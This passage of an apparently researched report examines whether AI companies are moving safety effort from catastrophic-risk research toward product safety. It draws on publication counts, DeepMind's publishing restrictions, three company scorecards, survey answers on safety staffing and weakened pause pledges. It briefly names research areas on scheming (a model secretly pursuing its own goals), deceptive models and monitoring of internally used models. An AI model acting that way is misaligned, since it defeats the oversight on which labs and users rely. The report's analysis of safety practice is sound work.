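| Stein-Perlman's list | Included as a failure of human oversight, or left out as a reliability problem like hallucination | One more paper on extreme risks, or no change |

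The language model that Strauss and colleagues used didn't follow the definition closely. It put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment and other headings, where they added to the evidence that companies concentrate on work before release. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted such papers again in their keyword search, where they add to the 4%. The same paper can therefore support the claim that companies neglect deployment and slightly reduce the measured neglect.

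Sycophancy research is hard to classify, and such cases are common in this field. With only 9 or 12 papers from a company in a year, classifying two or three of them differently can reverse a trend. A count shows a trend reliably only if the same person applies the same rule throughout, and even then the trend covers only the papers that the rule includes.

### Research that the counts miss

Companies also decide which papers outsiders can count. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, as Nolan recounts, and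 made it especially hard to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some staff couldn't publish their papers at all. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind, he wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined, to the point where he no longer felt he could effectively do the work he thought most important. Finke also mentioned safety researchers he knows at DeepMind who find it harder than before to get resources or permission to publish.

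These accounts make Google DeepMind's falling count difficult to interpret. The company may have done less catastrophic-risk research in 2025, or it may have done as much and published less. Strauss and colleagues found that its output of generative AI papers of every kind had already dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, so the decline isn't limited to safety research. An embargo also delays some papers into the following year. A paper ready in October 2025 might have come out in April 2026, which could account for part of the recovery.

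Withholding could distort the study by Strauss and colleagues even more. If companies are most reluctant to release papers on the weaknesses of their own products, a count of publications will miss deployment-stage research in particular. Companies might be studying harms from their products in some depth without publishing the results. That would be better for users than not studying them at all, but regulators and outside researchers would learn nothing from it.

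A search for papers won't find some public research, including posts on Anthropic's alignment blog and results that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers publish only as blog posts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counted both papers and blog posts and listed 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. Stein-Perlman's list, as extended, has 20, 9, 9 and 1 for that year. The two aren't strictly comparable because their entries were selected differently, but Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is smaller in the broader count, at 7 rather than 11.

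A count can also stay the same while the research changes. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from aiming to fully reverse-engineer a model. The team now preferred to start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and check progress on tasks with measurable results. Most classifications would put papers from both the old and new approaches under "mechanistic interpretability".

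Someone looking for drift might see it here, because methods that work on concrete problems are easier to put into a product. The team said it chose this approach because it wanted to help make very advanced AI safe and thought this was more likely to succeed. If that is right, the work became more practical without changing its purpose. To check, an outsider would have to read the team's next papers and see whether they address deceptive models or customer complaints.

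## Company scorecards and how little they say about research

Besides publishing safety papers, AI companies test models before release, decide who can stop a launch, and make promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Scorecards grade companies on this wider set of practices. Three of the most detailed are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, and the ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management. All three are more informative about what companies have promised or disclosed than about what their researchers work on.

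### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its first index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, graded six companies on 42 indicators. The fourth, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37. An indicator is a specific practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The institute's staff gather evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and also survey the companies. They compile everything into grading sheets for a panel of outside experts.

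The 2026 panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. They graded companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer gives a company one letter per domain, not one per indicator. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

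Only one of the 37 indicators counts technical safety research, and its evidence is Stein-Perlman's list of papers on extreme risks. It is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, and reviewers may weigh those four however they like, so it has no fixed share of the grade. If they weighed all four equally, research would make up 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of the overall grade, or about 4%. A company that went from an F to an A on research would then gain about 0.17 points, roughly half the distance from a C to a C+.

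Research may count for more than that in practice. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and ranked them above the rest in this domain only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. But more research doesn't necessarily earn a better grade. One reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", so a lab that doubled its interpretability team might get no credit from that reviewer.

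The panel's views also affect how high the grades are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies for releasing their models' weights, even though customers can then add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable point about product safety, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

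A strict panel lowers every company's grades, but it doesn't create a trend if its members stay the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, two reviewers left and one joined. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and in 2024 some domains may have had as few as four graders. Replacing one of four reviewers with someone who grades a full letter lower reduces the average by 0.25 points, most of the difference between a C+ and a C.

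### Current harms and existential safety

The index can still provide a rough test of whether labs are moving effort from catastrophic-risk research to product safety. If they were, we might expect its current harms grades to rise relative to its existential safety grades. The current harms domain is the closest to product safety, since it covers models' results on safety benchmarks, whether companies watermark AI-generated content, and how they treat users' data. The existential safety domain is the closest to catastrophic-risk research. Besides the paper list, it covers companies' plans for controlling very capable AI, their monitoring of models used internally, and their help for outside researchers.

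Each cell below gives the grade for current harms, then the grade for existential safety, then the gap between them in grade points.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | B-, D+ (1.4) | D+, D- (0.6) | C+, D (1.3) |
| July 2025 | B-, D (1.7) | B, F (3.0) | C+, D- (1.6) |
| December 2025 | C+, D (1.3) | C-, D (0.7) | C, D (1.0) |
| July 2026 | B-, D+ (1.4) | C, D+ (0.7) | C, D (1.0) |

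The gap barely changed between the last two editions. Anthropic and OpenAI each improved by one step in both domains, and Google DeepMind's grades stayed the same. Over the whole period, the gap changed little at Anthropic and OpenAI and narrowed slightly at Google DeepMind. These grades therefore don't support the drift hypothesis, but they are too unstable to be strong evidence against it.

OpenAI's scorecard grades are unstable. Between July and December 2025, it fell from a B to a C- on current harms and rose from an F to a D on existential safety, which shrank the gap between the two grades by more than two points. The work of its safety staff is unlikely to have changed that much. In July, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity", one of the few direct comments on staffing in any scorecard. The December edition omitted this advice, although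 OpenAI had given no figures showing that it had rebuilt that capacity.

The domains also changed between editions. In 2024 the current harms domain included carbon offsets and the collection of training data from websites. During 2025 the institute dropped two tests of how well models withstand attacks and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. In 2026 it added two indicators, one on major safety incidents and how companies respond to them and one on military use. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an airstrike on a school in Iran. This criticism has little to do with whether Anthropic's researchers study deception or chatbot politeness. The existential safety domain has kept the same four indicators since July 2025, so its recent grades are easier to compare.

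Even with a fixed set of indicators, a grade for a company's practices wouldn't measure the effort behind them. Suppose that lawsuits over users' suicides lead a company to hire fifty people to work on how its chatbot treats users in distress. The company now does more product safety work, but the same lawsuits may lower its grade for current harms. On existential safety, the Future of Life Institute holds that a company's strategy should become more sophisticated as its ambitions grow, so a lab that does the same amount of research while building much more powerful models could deserve a lower grade.

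The letter grades also leave out some information. OpenAI's overall grade went from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and one passage of the 2026 report still gives the grade as C+. A one-step change in a domain grade might reflect an equally small change in score.

### The survey question about teams

In its survey, the institute comes closest to asking about drift directly. It asks companies to describe each team that works mainly on technical safety research, and to distinguish "immediate product safety", such as jailbreak prevention, from "forward-looking/fundamental research", such as model organisms and interpretability. It also asks for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team. If the big labs answered these questions every year, outsiders could track the balance between the two kinds of work without counting papers.

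Companies have become more willing to return the survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) gave substantial answers to its 85 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. In 2026 five of the nine companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) returned a shorter, 35-question version.

The question about teams has produced very few numbers, and none from the three leading labs.

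| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said it had multiple teams | Named seven areas of work, no numbers | Named eight areas of work, no numbers |
| Anthropic | No survey response | Named teams, no numbers | Named teams, no numbers |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| xAI | Three people on one team, one on another | No answer to this question | No survey response |
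| Z.ai | Declined to answer | 20 to 30 people on three teams | More than 10 people on one team |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | Named teams, no numbers |

xAI reported only three people on a team that combined forward-looking research with work such as jailbreak prevention, and one person on product safety. The figures don't show how the three-person team divided its effort between research and its other work.

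Z.ai's two staffing figures cover different groups, so they don't show that it cut its safety staff by half or more in 2026. The figure that the Future of Life Institute recorded in December combined Z.ai's evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and post-training staff do much besides safety. The company preferred not to describe what the teams worked on. Its 2026 answer, "10+", is a minimum and covers only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety.

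OpenAI's list is mostly catastrophic-risk research, including mechanistic interpretability, oversight and control, and work against scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals). OpenAI added "Preparedness", its program for dangerous capabilities, to the list in 2026. The list is weak evidence that these subjects still had staff. It doesn't show how many people worked on each, and OpenAI didn't sort the subjects into product safety and forward-looking research as the survey had asked.

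Companies have little reason to be more forthcoming. They get credit in the index for returning the survey, and in 2024 the institute lowered the transparency grade by one step for any company that didn't engage with it. But Google DeepMind counts as having responded in 2026 even though it left the team question blank. The institute could add an indicator for whether a company discloses its safety staffing, so that not disclosing it would at least count against the company.

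### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched his scorecard in 2024. He wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he had collected actions labs could take to improve safety and evaluated some labs on them. His concern was existential catastrophe, so the site was not meant to cover most product safety. In 2025 he replaced the original with a new version, redoing the content from scratch. Readers could click on a company, a category or a single score to see the reasons behind it. He weighted the criteria and categories by how important he thought they were.

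In the safety research category, Anthropic appears to have scored 70%, Google DeepMind 52% and OpenAI 35%, judging from a copy of the site's front page. A lab could do well in that category and badly in others. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0% on planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves difficult.

These research scores assess labs' research more directly than any grade in the AI Safety Index. But each is one person's judgment of how much a lab did compared with what he thought it should do. Anthropic's score of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of its safety staff worked on catastrophic risk, or that it did twice as much research as OpenAI.

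When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it had so many numbers, then, and another asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman told the first reader that the numbers were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute, and one of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the interesting parts of a large amount of text. These replies fairly defend the numbers as a guide to the site, but they don't make the numbers suitable for measuring change.

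Stein-Perlman's scores can't be used to track a trend, because Stein-Perlman didn't score the labs repeatedly by the same criteria. The 2024 and 2025 versions had different content, and Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

Jan Leike complained that OpenAI's Superalignment team had too little computing power, but a commenter on the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, reported having heard OpenAI employees outside the team complain that it had too much. This is hearsay, but both complaints could be true, since a team can have more than its colleagues think fair and less than it needs or was promised. Settling the question would require OpenAI's internal figures, which no scorecard had.

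### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's ratings are narrower than the other two, covering only companies' safety frameworks. Its 65 criteria are based on how other dangerous industries manage risk and fall into four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them and setting thresholds, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Scores range from 0%, for a framework with nothing that meets the criteria, to 100%, for one that meets them fully. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

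A few people can write a good framework without anyone at the company doing new research. It might set precise thresholds, name an executive who can stop a launch and require an outside audit. A lab with a hundred excellent interpretability researchers could still score badly because its thresholds are vague. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in 2025, although Google DeepMind has more than four times as many papers on the list of extreme-risk research.

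A framework's promises are indirectly connected to what researchers work on, because somebody has to carry them out. If a company commits to testing every major model for the ability to help build biological weapons, it needs people who can run those tests. But the commitment doesn't show how many people the company assigns to the tests or whether it took those people off other safety work.

The three scorecards are not independent of each other. In July 2025 SaferAI carried out the analysis for the safety frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's index. In 2026 the institute again used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel did the grading. The index also takes its evidence on technical research from AI Lab Watch's paper list, and its first edition used the IAPS study when assessing companies' existential safety strategies.

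Sharing evidence is sensible because it saves three small organizations from reading the same documents separately, but mistakes can spread. Stein-Perlman mostly left out papers that labs wrote with outside researchers, so reviewers for the index may underrate a lab that collaborates a lot. SaferAI and the index both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second on safety frameworks, but their rankings are partly based on the same analysis.

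### Weaker promises to pause

Scorecards are more useful for tracking companies' commitments, because old and new versions of a policy can be compared line by line. The clearest finding of the 2026 index is that four companies have weakened or dropped promises to stop if their models become too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fall behind its models | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
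| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold if its safety measures aren't ready | First a statement that it might do so, then no commitment |
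| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level | Continue development with safeguards |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that imposing strong safeguards on itself regardless of its competitors could be counterproductive, because if the most careful lab stops and the others don't, less careful labs will build the most powerful models. OpenAI's exception for competitors' behavior rests on a similar concern. The index contains no comparable explanation from Google DeepMind or Meta.

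The argument has some merit, but so does the reviewers' reply. If every company's promise depends on what its rivals do, each can cite the others as a reason not to stop. Anthropic's version also lets Anthropic judge whether it has a significant lead. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these calls depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

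The weaker pledges are evidence of what the companies are willing to give up for safety, and they give good reason to suspect that commercial pressure is changing the companies' priorities. But they don't indicate that researchers have moved to product safety. Anthropic weakened its pledge in 2026 and kept publishing papers on extreme risks at about the same pace as the year before. Meta dropped its promise to stop in the same update that added loss of control to the risks its framework covers. A company that no longer plans to pause might need more catastrophic-risk research, because it will have to make dangerous models safe while it continues to build them.
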